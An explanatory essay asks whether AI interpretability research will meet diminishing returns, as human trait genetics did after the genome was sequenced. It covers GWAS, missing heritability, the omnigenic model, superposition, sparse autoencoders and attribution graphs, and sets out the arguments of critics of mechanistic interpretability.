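# Could AI interpretability yield less and less explanation, as biology did after the human genome?

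## Reading a genome and reading a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained system arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious part, looks for the explanation in the system's internal parts and their interactions. Researchers can copy out every number inside the system they study, an advantage that biologists rarely have. Human geneticists gained something like it in 2003, when the Human Genome Project was completed. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2022) describes the high hopes at the time for a full account of how genes shape traits. Excitement soon gave way to disappointment, because the genetic differences that researchers found accounted for only a small part of the variation in complex diseases. Interpretability may follow the same course, but that depends largely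 on how much reading a network explains compared with reading a genome.

### What the two records hold

A human genome is a sequence of about three billion letters in a four-letter alphabet, and nearly every cell carries two copies, one from each parent. At most positions everyone has the same letter, and a place where people's DNA differs is called a variant. The sequence does not show which genes are active in which cells, what the person has eaten, breathed or been infected by, or what effect any given letter has. Researchers cannot simply look up a letter's effect, because most of the variants that affect complex traits lie outside the stretches that code for proteins.

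A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, which can number in the billions or trillions, set the strength of the connections between its parts and stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values those parts take on a given input, so they change with every new prompt (the text a user gives the model). The weights are more like a genome, while the activations are more like a recording of what a cell is doing at a given moment, which geneticists have to obtain through separate and costly measurements. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* warns that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation" and do little to help predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

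### From variants to traits

Geneticists connect variants to traits with a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, which tests each of millions of variants separately for a statistical link with a trait. A typical variant comes in two versions, and a person, having two copies of the genome, carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of whichever version the researchers choose to count. The study then fits a straight line:

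y = μ + βx + ε

Here y is the trait, x is the count, μ is a baseline and ε covers everything else that makes people differ. The slope β is the average change in the trait for each extra copy. Researchers usually add age and measures of ancestry to the equation. Ancestry can be correlated with both a variant and a way of life, which can link the variant to the trait even when the variant has no effect.

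The share of variation that a variant explains depends on its slope and on how common it is. Let p be the frequency of the counted version. If people mate at random, a fraction p² of them carry two copies, 2p(1 − p) carry one and (1 − p)² carry none, which gives the count x a variance of 2p(1 − p). Multiplying x by β multiplies that variance by β², so the variant contributes

2p(1 − p)β²

to the variance of the trait. With the trait measured in standard deviations, its total variance is 1 and the expression is the share explained. Take p = 0.3 and β = 0.02. The result is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.0004 = 0.000168, or about 0.017%. For height, where a standard deviation is roughly 7 centimetres, such a variant adds 1.4 millimetres per copy, and it would take about 3,000 independent variants of this size to account for half of the variation. Geneticists call a trait polygenic when many variants influence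 it, each with a small effect.

Small effects also require large studies to detect. A GWAS runs so many tests that researchers accept a link only if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 times in 100 million. By the standard calculation, a study needs about 180,000 people to have an even chance of detecting the variant in the example. Halving β cuts the variance explained to a quarter, so the study needs four times as many people.

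The slope is a limited explanation. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a strong link identifies a stretch of DNA but not which letter in it is responsible. The slope is also a population average. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* explains that the slope, β, changes with the frequency of the variant when one copy does not have exactly half the effect of two, even if the underlying biology stays the same.

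Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is due to genetic differences:

H² = Var(G) / Var(P)

Var(P) is the total variance of the trait, and Var(G) is the variance of its genetic component. A narrower version of heritability, written h², counts only genetic effects that add together. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* traces it to breeders who wanted to predict the results of selection. Geneticists can estimate heritability without identifying any variants, for example by checking how much more alike identical twins are than non-identical ones. This gave them a target to measure their explanations against long before they had any.

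Heritability is easy to misread. *From observational to dynamic genetics* cautions that it describes differences between people, so a heritability of 80% for height does not mean that 80% of any one person's height came from genes. Nor does low heritability mean that genes are unimportant. In an example from *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, genes build hands with five fingers, but much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with tools and machines. Heritability also depends on time and place. Brandes and colleagues expect the heritability of height to rise as societies grow richer, because differences in nutrition will contribute less.

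### Neurons, features and circuits

An artificial neuron is far simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes on one number, often after replacing a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). A layer of n neurons therefore produces n numbers, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, gave interpretability much of its working vocabulary. A feature is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, that stands for one concept, such as a curve or a dog's head. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. The study also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.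 Such a polysemantic neuron makes the weights around it hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### How two neurons can hold three features

A leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this in training. For example, suppose three arrows of length 1 point from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, so that each pair is 120 degrees apart. The face's two dimensions represent two neurons, and the arrows represent three features, A, B and C. The network stores an input by adding the arrows of the active features. It reads a feature by measuring how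 far the sum extends along that feature's arrow. Each arrow extends 1 along itself and cos 120° = −½ along each of the others.

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the feature is read exactly. When two are active, each is read at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so the network represents the input the same way as one with no active features.

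Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often such collisions occur. If each feature is active on a fraction q of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on a fraction 3q² − 2q³, which is about 0.03% of inputs when q = 1%. Giving A and B perpendicular directions and dropping C instead produces an error whenever C is active, on 1% of inputs, so sharing causes far fewer errors. When features are active half the time, both schemes go wrong on half of all inputs, but sharing spoils two or three features at once while dropping C spoils only one. Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch in their trained networks, which represented only the most important features when features were common and added more as features became rarer.

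Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They also bring a worse kind of interference. When five features form a pentagon in a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and one active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies this positive overlap as the harmful kind, though a network can suppress weak false signals by subtracting a small constant from each reading. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the expected damage depends on both the overlap and how often the other features are present. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the geometry in their toy models carries over to real networks.

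### Unpacking the features and tracing their effects

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply it to language models. They recorded a model's activations at one place on a large body of text, then trained the SAE to rewrite each set of activations, a, as a sum of a few features from a long learned list:

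f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

In the first line, the matrix E compares the activations with every entry on the list, and the offsets b push weak matches below zero, where they are set to zero. The result, f, holds one strength per feature and is usually much longer than a. In the second line, each column of D is the direction of one feature. Adding the columns in proportion to f, plus a constant c, gives the reconstruction â. Training minimises the loss L, whose first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term adds up the strengths in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a smaller sum. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common newer form that penalises the number of active features and passes a strength on only if it exceeds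 a learned threshold.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features and only one active per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight, because it would have a separate feature for every input.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for the model's neurons. The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs and "error nodes", which hold whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times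 the strength of the connection between them, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers then prune the weak ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features leading to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to give the answer, Austin. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they checked it with perturbations, deliberate changes to one part of the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered Sacramento. At first the method did not explain attention, the machinery that moves information between words, so a graph could show what information had moved but not why.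 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added attention to the graphs.

### Four ways to measure a return

Explanatory return is the gain in explanation, on a stated measure, from a given amount of added research effort. The measure has to be stated because "explanation" can mean several things. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. This definition doesn't include the share of variation explained, which is the quantity geneticists most often report.

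| Measure | In genetics | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Share accounted for | Variance in a trait that known variants explain | Activations or behaviour that known features reproduce |
| Prediction of new cases | Traits of people outside the original study | Responses to prompts nobody has tried |
| Success of interventions | Altering a gene has the expected effect | Suppressing or boosting a feature has the expected effect |
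| Usefulness for decisions | Whom to screen, which drug to prescribe | Whether to release a model, what to monitor or repair |

These measures can move in different directions. When Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of features, a larger share of the influence in their graphs ran through features rather than error nodes, with "large but diminishing returns". But the effects of perturbing the stand-in became a slightly worse guide to the effects of perturbing the real model. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and found the opposite tradeoff in a design called Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets also work alone. It did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction but much better at separating one concept from another, and its lead in separating concepts grew with the size of the SAE.

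Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to tell why two scores differ. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data, with 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. One type of SAE, which picks its features one after another, improved its reconstruction by fitting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Artificial data can't establish how often this happens in language models, but the result shows that an SAE can account for a larger share of the data without improving our understanding. The share accounted for also depends on the measure used. He et al. found that letting more features be active barely changed how much of the variance in activations their SAEs captured, but generally brought the model's performance closer to normal.

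A genetic finding can be valuable to patients even if geneticists can't account for most of the variation in any complex trait. For example, doctors routinely test for a single variant, HLA-B\*57:01, before they prescribe the HIV drug abacavir, because carriers can have a dangerous reaction to the drug.

Expectations for interpretability fall into three broad views. The first is that each round of research will explain less than the last, as happened with complex traits, because each behaviour depends on many small parts whose effects vary with context. The second is that networks will be easier to explain than genomes, because researchers can observe every part, rerun any input and change whatever they like. The third is that full explanation is the wrong goal, and that partial knowledge is enough if it helps people predict, control or repair the systems they use.

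## What genetics found once genomes could be read

Whether biology hit diminishing returns after the genome depends partly on how much people had expected. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, many experts thought that humans had around 100,000 genes, according to the science writer Philip Ball in *We are not machines*. The sequence contained only about 20,000 that code for proteins. The Harvard biostatistician John Quackenbush, in *Looking back at the first twenty years of genomics*, prefers a figure of about 25,000, which is still not far above the nearly 20,000 genes of a one-millimetre nematode worm. He recalls that when the draft sequence came out in 2001, many people claimed that a nearly complete list of genes would quickly reveal the genetic roots of most human diseases.

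Geneticists also expected each disease to have few genetic causes. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) says they were looking for "a handful of moderate-effect loci", or places in the genome. In 1999, researchers who compared siblings with autism found no strong signals and concluded that perhaps 15 or more loci must contribute, which seemed strikingly high at the time. Researchers soon found about six million common variants by comparing genomes, and many scientists came to believe that some of these would account for common diseases. Cheap chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants at once then let them test this idea with genome-wide association studies (GWAS).

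### Where the missing heritability was

The first of these studies found real links, but they explained very little. Height became the standard test case because it is easy to measure and about 80% heritable. By 2010, studies of tens of thousands of people had identified about 50 variants that affect height, which together accounted for about 5% of the variation. Geneticists called the gap between 5% and 80% "missing heritability". A larger study that year, with more than 180,000 people, increased the total to 180 places in the genome, which accounted for just over 10% of the variation. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the team estimated that finding every other common variant with effects of similar size would raise this to only about 16%.

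Researchers proposed several explanations for the rest, including rare variants with large effects, interactions between genes, and chemical marks on DNA that parents might pass on. The main explanation turned out to be simpler: common variants together account for much of it. In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) estimated how much of the variation in height all the common variants on a chip explain together, without identifying which ones matter.

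They used 294,831 variants from 3,925 people, none of them close relatives. Even strangers differ slightly in how much of their DNA matches, and if genes affect height, pairs who match more closely should also be closer in height. For two people j and k, whose heights y are in standard deviations, the expected squared difference is

E[(yⱼ − yₖ)²] = 2V_P − 2V_G Aⱼₖ

Here Aⱼₖ is the pair's genetic similarity across all the variants, on a scale where an average pair of strangers scores about zero. V_P is the total variance in height, and V_G is the part that the variants capture. A plot of squared differences against similarity should therefore show a line with a value of 2V_P at zero similarity and a slope of −2V_G. Yang and colleagues found a value of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, which gives V_P = 0.99 and V_G = 0.505, so the variants capture 51% of the variance. Their main analysis, which fitted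 the same relationship more precisely, gave 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

So common variants explained about nine times as much as the 50 identified ones did. Most had effects too small to pass the GWAS threshold. Peter Visscher, one of the study's co-authors, described most of the heritability as undetected rather than missing, at a workshop summarised by NHGRI (2019), the US genome research institute. Yang and colleagues also suggested a reason for the gap between 45% and 80%. A chip reads only a sample of variants, and these are imperfect proxies for nearby variants that affect height. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 54%. Assuming that the variants responsible were also rarer than those on the chip raised it to 84%, give or take 16 points, which would close the gap.

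This result distinguished the total variation that DNA captures from the part researchers can trace to specific variants. Tracing more of it required far larger studies. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and identified 12,111 variants independently linked to height. In people of European ancestry, these account for about 40% of the variation, which is most of what common variants can explain.

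| Height study | People | Variants or places identified | Share of variation | Average share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2010 | Tens of thousands | About 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2010 | 180,000 | 180 | 10% | 0.06% |
| 2014 | About 250,000 | 697 | 16% | 0.023% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% | 0.0033% |

The last figure in the table is 0.40 / 12,111 = 0.000033, or about one part in 30,000. A variant that explains that share of the variance in height and has a frequency of 30% adds about 0.6 millimetres per copy, by the formula 2p(1 − p)β².

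This can be read as a clear case of diminishing returns. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of people studied grew thirtyfold, but the share of variation explained grew only fourfold. Returns also diminish when geneticists accept weaker signals from the same data. Quackenbush notes that nearly 2,000 variants were needed to explain 21% of the variation in height and 9,500 to explain 29%, so the last 7,500 added just 8 points. Still, the share rose past the forecast of 16%, which covered only variants with effects like those already found. Most of the remaining variants had smaller effects. Later forecasts were too optimistic. Researchers using UK data had predicted that 6,000 to 7,000 variants would explain more than 90% of the variation that common variants can explain, but Yengo and colleagues needed around 10,000 to explain 80–90% of it.

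Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, returned to the first question with whole genomes instead of chips. They analysed 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and 40 million variants, some carried by only about one in 10,000 copies of the genome. They compared the share of variation these variants captured with the heritability they estimated from relatives in the same study. Across 34 traits, the variants captured 88% of the family-based figure on average, with 68 points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For height, they captured 71% of the variation, which is about 80% of the family-based heritability of 88%. For 15 traits, the study found no significant difference between the two estimates. The ratio of the two was lowest, at 34%, for the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends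 of chromosomes.

Identifying individual variants again lagged far behind estimating their combined effect. In a GWAS of the same 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues found 12,129 links between variants and traits. These explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants and 11% of that due to rare ones. That works out to about 7.5% of the variation in an average trait, compared with the 28% captured by whole genomes.

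How much of the missing heritability appears to have been recovered also depends on the estimate used as the target. Twin estimates assume that identical twins do not have more similar environments than non-identical ones, and Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, warned that more sequencing would not fix methodological problems like this. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, from the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, compares three recent methods, all of which put average heritability near 30%. It argues that estimates from relatives also pick up an unknown amount of shared environment, which would mean that some of the gap was never genetic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both camps accept the new result as settling the debate but disagree about what it means.

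There may not be much left to find in the rarest variants. When Wainschtein and colleagues added variants below their frequency cut-off, their estimates changed by only about 6% on average, though they consider the statistics for such variants unreliable. Sequences and Consequences' *Is missing heritability actually missing?* similarly argues from evolutionary theory that rare variants contribute much only to traits under strong natural selection, and that most of the selection researchers have measured is far weaker.

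### Why so much of the genome matters

Recovering the heritability left a harder problem. Pritchard (2018), in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, asked why the strongest GWAS hits contribute so little and why so much of the genome contributes at all. For schizophrenia, the 108 places in the genome GWAS had identified accounted for only about 10% of the explained variance, and his group estimated that around half of all common variants had some statistical link to the disease.

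For height, Boyle and colleagues estimated that proportion at 62%. Most of these variants have no effect themselves and are only near one that does, but the analysis still implied that more than 100,000 variants have effects of their own. To check that such small effects were real, the researchers noted which version of each variant seemed to increase height in a large study, then looked at the same variants in a smaller, independent one. On average, the effects were in the same direction in both studies, even among variants that an ordinary GWAS would dismiss as noise. The median variant had an effect of 0.14 millimetres, a tenth of the median among those that passed the GWAS threshold.

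The signals were also in surprising places. They were concentrated in DNA that is active in the relevant tissue, such as the brain for schizophrenia, but only weakly concentrated in genes with an obviously relevant function. Genes active mainly in the brain contributed more per variant, but genes active in most tissues contributed more in total because there are so many of them. In schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, the functional category that contributed most was the largest one, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins.

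Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to make sense of this. It has three steps:

1. A modest number of "core" genes affect the trait directly.
2. Genes regulate one another through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells is only a few steps from a core gene and can slightly change its activity.
3. The other, "peripheral" genes vastly outnumber the core genes, so their small effects add up to most of the heritability.

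Suppose 10,000 genes are active in a tissue and 100 of them are core genes, each contributing 20 times as much to the variance in a trait as a peripheral gene. If each peripheral gene contributes one unit, the core genes contribute 100 × 20 = 2,000 units and the peripheral genes 9,900, or 83% of the total. Someone who studied variants in order of importance would start with the core genes but would soon spend nearly all their time on genes with no special connection to the trait. In a follow-up to the paper, Boyle (2017) concluded that geneticists can no longer expect every variant that affects a disease to have a straightforward mechanism.

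Liu, Li and Pritchard made the model more precise in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (2019). As *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* summarises their definitions, the product of a core gene affects the trait without working through the regulation of another gene, while a peripheral gene acts only by regulating core genes. They also assumed that the expected trait is a linear function of how active each core gene is:

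T = γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + γ_M X_M

Here X is a core gene's activity, γ is its effect on the trait and M is the number of core genes. Each X varies between people partly because of variants close to that gene and partly because of distant variants that act through other genes. The distant variants have more influence on the trait because a peripheral gene often regulates several core genes at once.

A simple case shows how large the advantage can be. Take 100 core genes with equal effects, and let nearby variants supply 30% of the genetic variance in each gene's activity and distant ones 70%. If the distant effects on different core genes are unrelated, distant variants also supply 70% of the genetic variance in the trait. Now let those effects have a correlation of just 0.1 between any two core genes. The nearby variants still contribute 100 × 0.3 = 30 units, but the distant ones contribute

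100 × 0.7 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 763

which is 96% of the total. Even weak coordination between core genes is enough to make almost all of the heritability indirect.

Later studies support parts of this account. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) found that a very large number of variants affect the level of urate in the blood, which also has recognisable core genes. Urate level is a much simpler trait than a disease, so few variants should affect it if diseases were complex only because they combine several simpler traits. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) reports that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes, through networks that differ strongly between cell types. Its evidence is qualitative and does not show how much of the heritability passes through these networks.

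The sharpest objection came in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018), where Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues argued that a common disease may not have a small set of core genes. Biological systems have many back-up mechanisms, so different combinations of small failures can lead to the same diagnosis in different patients. Wray and colleagues concluded that the search for core genes should not guide the design of experiments. Core genes would provide a fairly short explanation of each disease, but without them there may be no explanation shorter than the list of thousands of variants.

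Yengo and colleagues found that about 21% of the genome contained essentially all of the common-variant heritability of height in people of European ancestry. A control set of regions, built around randomly chosen variants with similar properties, contained only about 27% of that heritability. The height variants also clustered near genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth when damaged, with 25 of them around one such gene, *ACAN*. This is more concentrated than the omnigenic model might suggest, and it differs from some geneticists' prediction that large enough studies would implicate effectively every gene and region. The heritability is still spread across 7,209 separate stretches of DNA.

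### How natural selection hides the important genes

The even spread of effects may reflect which variants survive more than how genes build a trait. O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues made this argument in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (2019). A variant that badly disrupts an important gene tends to harm its carriers, so natural selection keeps it rare. Variants with mild effects, or in less important genes, can become common. The paper calls this effect "flattening" because it removes the peaks from the distribution of heritability across the genome.

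The formula for a variant's share, 2p(1 − p)β², makes the effect easy to see. A variant with a large effect of 0.2 standard deviations per copy, which selection holds to a frequency of 1 in 10,000, contributes

2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.2² ≈ 0.000008

A variant with an effect of 0.01 and a frequency of 30% contributes

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.01² = 0.000042

The second variant explains five times as much of the variation, even though its effect is one-twentieth as large. A ranking by variance explained would therefore put the less important gene first.

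Research on schizophrenia fits this account. Boyle and colleagues compared studies of rare variants, which tend to have larger effects, with the GWAS that found the 108 places. The rare variants pointed clearly to genes involved in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The GWAS found some hits near such genes, but no functional category stood out statistically. This supports the hope that a trait has a comprehensible core, but it also means that the share of variation explained can be a poor guide to where that core is.

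### The same variant in different cells and populations

Even when geneticists know that a variant matters, they often can't say what it does. Most variants linked to complex traits lie outside protein-coding DNA, so they probably affect when and where genes are active. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains that transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off, usually act in groups, and that the same one can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. They gather at stretches of DNA called enhancers. The genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. One enhancer can influence several genes, some of them millions of letters away, and one gene can respond to many enhancers. The genome biologist Wendy Bickmore told the magazine it was "embarrassing" that, 25 years after the Human Genome Project,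 biologists still don't know where all the enhancers are or which genes they control.

One way to connect a variant to a gene is to test whether people who carry it have more or less of that gene's RNA, the working copy that cells make when a gene is active. Researchers have found tens of thousands of variants like this, but Quackenbush notes that they have tied few of them causally to a disease or other trait. Connally, Nazeen and colleagues tested the approach in *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function* (2022). They started with genes in which changes to the protein were already known to affect a trait, then looked at nearby variants associated with that trait. If the usual theory were right, many of those variants should also change the gene's activity. The standard methods found such a match for fewer than one gene in ten.

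Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues offered an explanation in *Systematic differences in discovery of genetic effects on gene expression and complex traits* (2023). The two kinds of study tend to find different variants. Studies of gene activity most easily detect strong effects close to where a gene starts, often in genes whose activity can vary without much harm. Trait studies more often point to genes that selection protects, whose regulation is complicated and differs between tissues. Selection keeps strong regulatory variants in those genes rare, so the most useful variants are the hardest to find in studies of gene activity. Measuring the wrong cell type or stage of development would make the match even worse. More data may help with both problems, but only if it is of a different kind, not just more genomes.

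Populations are another kind of context. Geneticists predict a trait from DNA with a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants in proportion to their estimated effects:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x and β are the copy counts and slopes from a GWAS. The score that Yengo and colleagues built from their 12,111 variants predicted 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10–20% in other groups. It did worst in people of African ancestry, at around 10%.

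The evidence mostly suggests that height works similarly in different populations. The estimated effects of the same variants were similar across ancestry groups, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. A score can still lose accuracy because most of its variants are markers for unidentified variants nearby, and a marker that is reliably inherited with its neighbour in one population may not be in another. Variant frequencies also differ, and a variant at 50% in one population and 5% in another contributes about five times as much variance in the first, even with an identical effect. Yengo and colleagues calculated that these two factors could explain up to about 84% of the loss of accuracy between European and African ancestries.

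In people of African ancestry, each copy of one version of the variant rs2463169 goes with about 2 millimetres (0.034 standard deviations) of extra height. In people of European ancestry, it has no detectable effect. The variant may really act differently in the two groups, or it may be a useful marker only in the first. As with any single variant, it is hard to be sure which. A score works equally well in either case in the population where researchers built it, so good prediction there is weak evidence that they understand the cause.

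### Which returns fell, and which did not

Height has been studied so many times that it offers a rare chance to measure directly what each increase in sample size adds. Yengo and colleagues did this by reanalysing three earlier studies along with parts of their own data. They found that different kinds of knowledge levelled off at very different sample sizes.

| What the studies identify | What happened as samples grew |
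|---|---|
| Broad biological pathways | Mostly visible with about 250,000 people |
| Nearby genes known to cause growth disorders | The excess over chance levelled off above 1.5 million |
| Separate regions of the genome | Growth slowed above 2.5 million |
| Genes linked through their activity | Levelled off above 4 million |
| Individual variants | Still rising almost in proportion to sample size |

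The share of variation explained by known variants therefore kept rising for more than a decade, and for height it has nearly reached the limit of what common variants can explain. Other traits are much further from that limit. Quackenbush cites 97 variants that together explained 2.7% of the variation in body mass index, whereas all common variants should explain a little over 20%. Yengo and colleagues estimate that, if other traits follow the same pattern as height, reaching a similar point would require data from about 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index.

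Prediction also improved, but its returns diminished within one population. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry raised the number of identified variants by 40% but improved prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points. Adding about a million people of other ancestries then improved prediction across all groups by more than 3.4 points, so the gain depended on whom the researchers added as well as how many.

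The study's best genetic score predicted height only about as well as the average height of a person's parents. The score, which used about 1.1 million variants, predicted roughly 45% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, while the parents' average predicts about 44%. The score does add information, because it can differ between siblings, and the two together predicted about 55%.

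Progress has been slowest on interventions. To predict what altering a gene will do, researchers first have to work out which gene a variant affects, in which cells and in what direction. Yengo and colleagues call this "a key bottleneck" for their own study and for every other GWAS. Among the successes, Boyle and colleagues point to variants that affect obesity through the genes *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which help determine how fat cells develop, and to the *C4* genes, which affect schizophrenia through the pruning of connections in the brain. But each took detailed work on a single place in the genome, and larger samples do little to shorten that work. Usefulness for decisions has progressed separately, since a single well-understood gene can be enough for a drug or a gene therapy.

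Ball describes the decades after the human genome was sequenced as "something of an anticlimax", with fewer new treatments than people had hoped for and drugs still found mostly by trial and error. But he rejects the idea that biology failed to deliver. In his view, the sequence explained little because genes were the wrong place to look for a complete explanation, and biologists have since learned a great deal about how cells use them. Cells of the same type can behave alike even when the exact mix of molecules inside them differs. Ball takes this as a sign that many causes lie at higher levels, in networks, cells and tissues, so a description of every molecule could miss them.

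Not all biologists welcomed this reading. Ball recalls that when he argued in *Nature* in 2013 that new findings about non-coding DNA had changed the story of the genome, some replied that their existing understanding was fine, and others asked what the public would gain from hearing how complicated things were. He also recalls people at Harvard's department of systems biology telling him that the problems with the conventional story were much worse than he thought. Geneticists who study heritability have a better answer to Ball than either group gave. They set out to account for the differences between people, and for height they have largely succeeded. Yengo and colleagues' results also lend Ball some support. The broad pathways behind height were already visible with a quarter of a million people, and the five million who came later mostly added detail and predictive power. Bickmore thinks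 that biologists now have "a handle on" how the genome works, even without the details.

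## The view that explanations will yield less and less

Some AI researchers think a capable model depends on a very long list of small contributions, much as height depends on thousands of tiny genetic effects. They therefore expect researchers to explain the common cases early and then explain less and less, even as they work harder.

### The exceptions that a summary leaves out

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times less. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that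 if simple rules could pick out pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its core features. But they think much of its complexity handles edge cases, the unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in these cases. For example, "it stops for pedestrians" might describe a driving system correctly on almost every trip, but an inspector could not use that description to predict what the system would do when someone in a carnival costume pushes a bicycle across a dark road.

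Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority after disappointing results, including a test in which SAEs were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

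That is a different complaint from diminishing returns, which would require good returns at first. The list of failures also omits attribution graphs, which were new at the time. The argument about compression is stronger, but it rules out less than it seems to. An explanation doesn't have to fit into one paragraph, since engineers work from manuals that nobody could memorise. Some of the terabytes probably store facts, and a researcher could explain how a model looks up a capital city without listing every capital. The argument is strongest if most exceptions have their own mechanisms, and much weaker if a few general mechanisms produce most of them.

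### An earlier argument from biology

Peter S. Park made a related argument in *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post from November 2022, before researchers began using SAEs on language models. Park thought biological systems were the best available comparison for large networks, and quoted the interpretability researcher Chris Olah: "The elegance of ML is the elegance of biology".

Park's central idea is computational irreducibility. The only way to learn what a computationally irreducible system will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is different, because astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Park argued that ecosystems, brains and the interactions between genomes and their environments are often irreducible, and that advanced AI systems acting in the world plausibly will be too. If so, the most efficient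 way to predict what such a system will do in some environment is to run it there rather than study its circuits.

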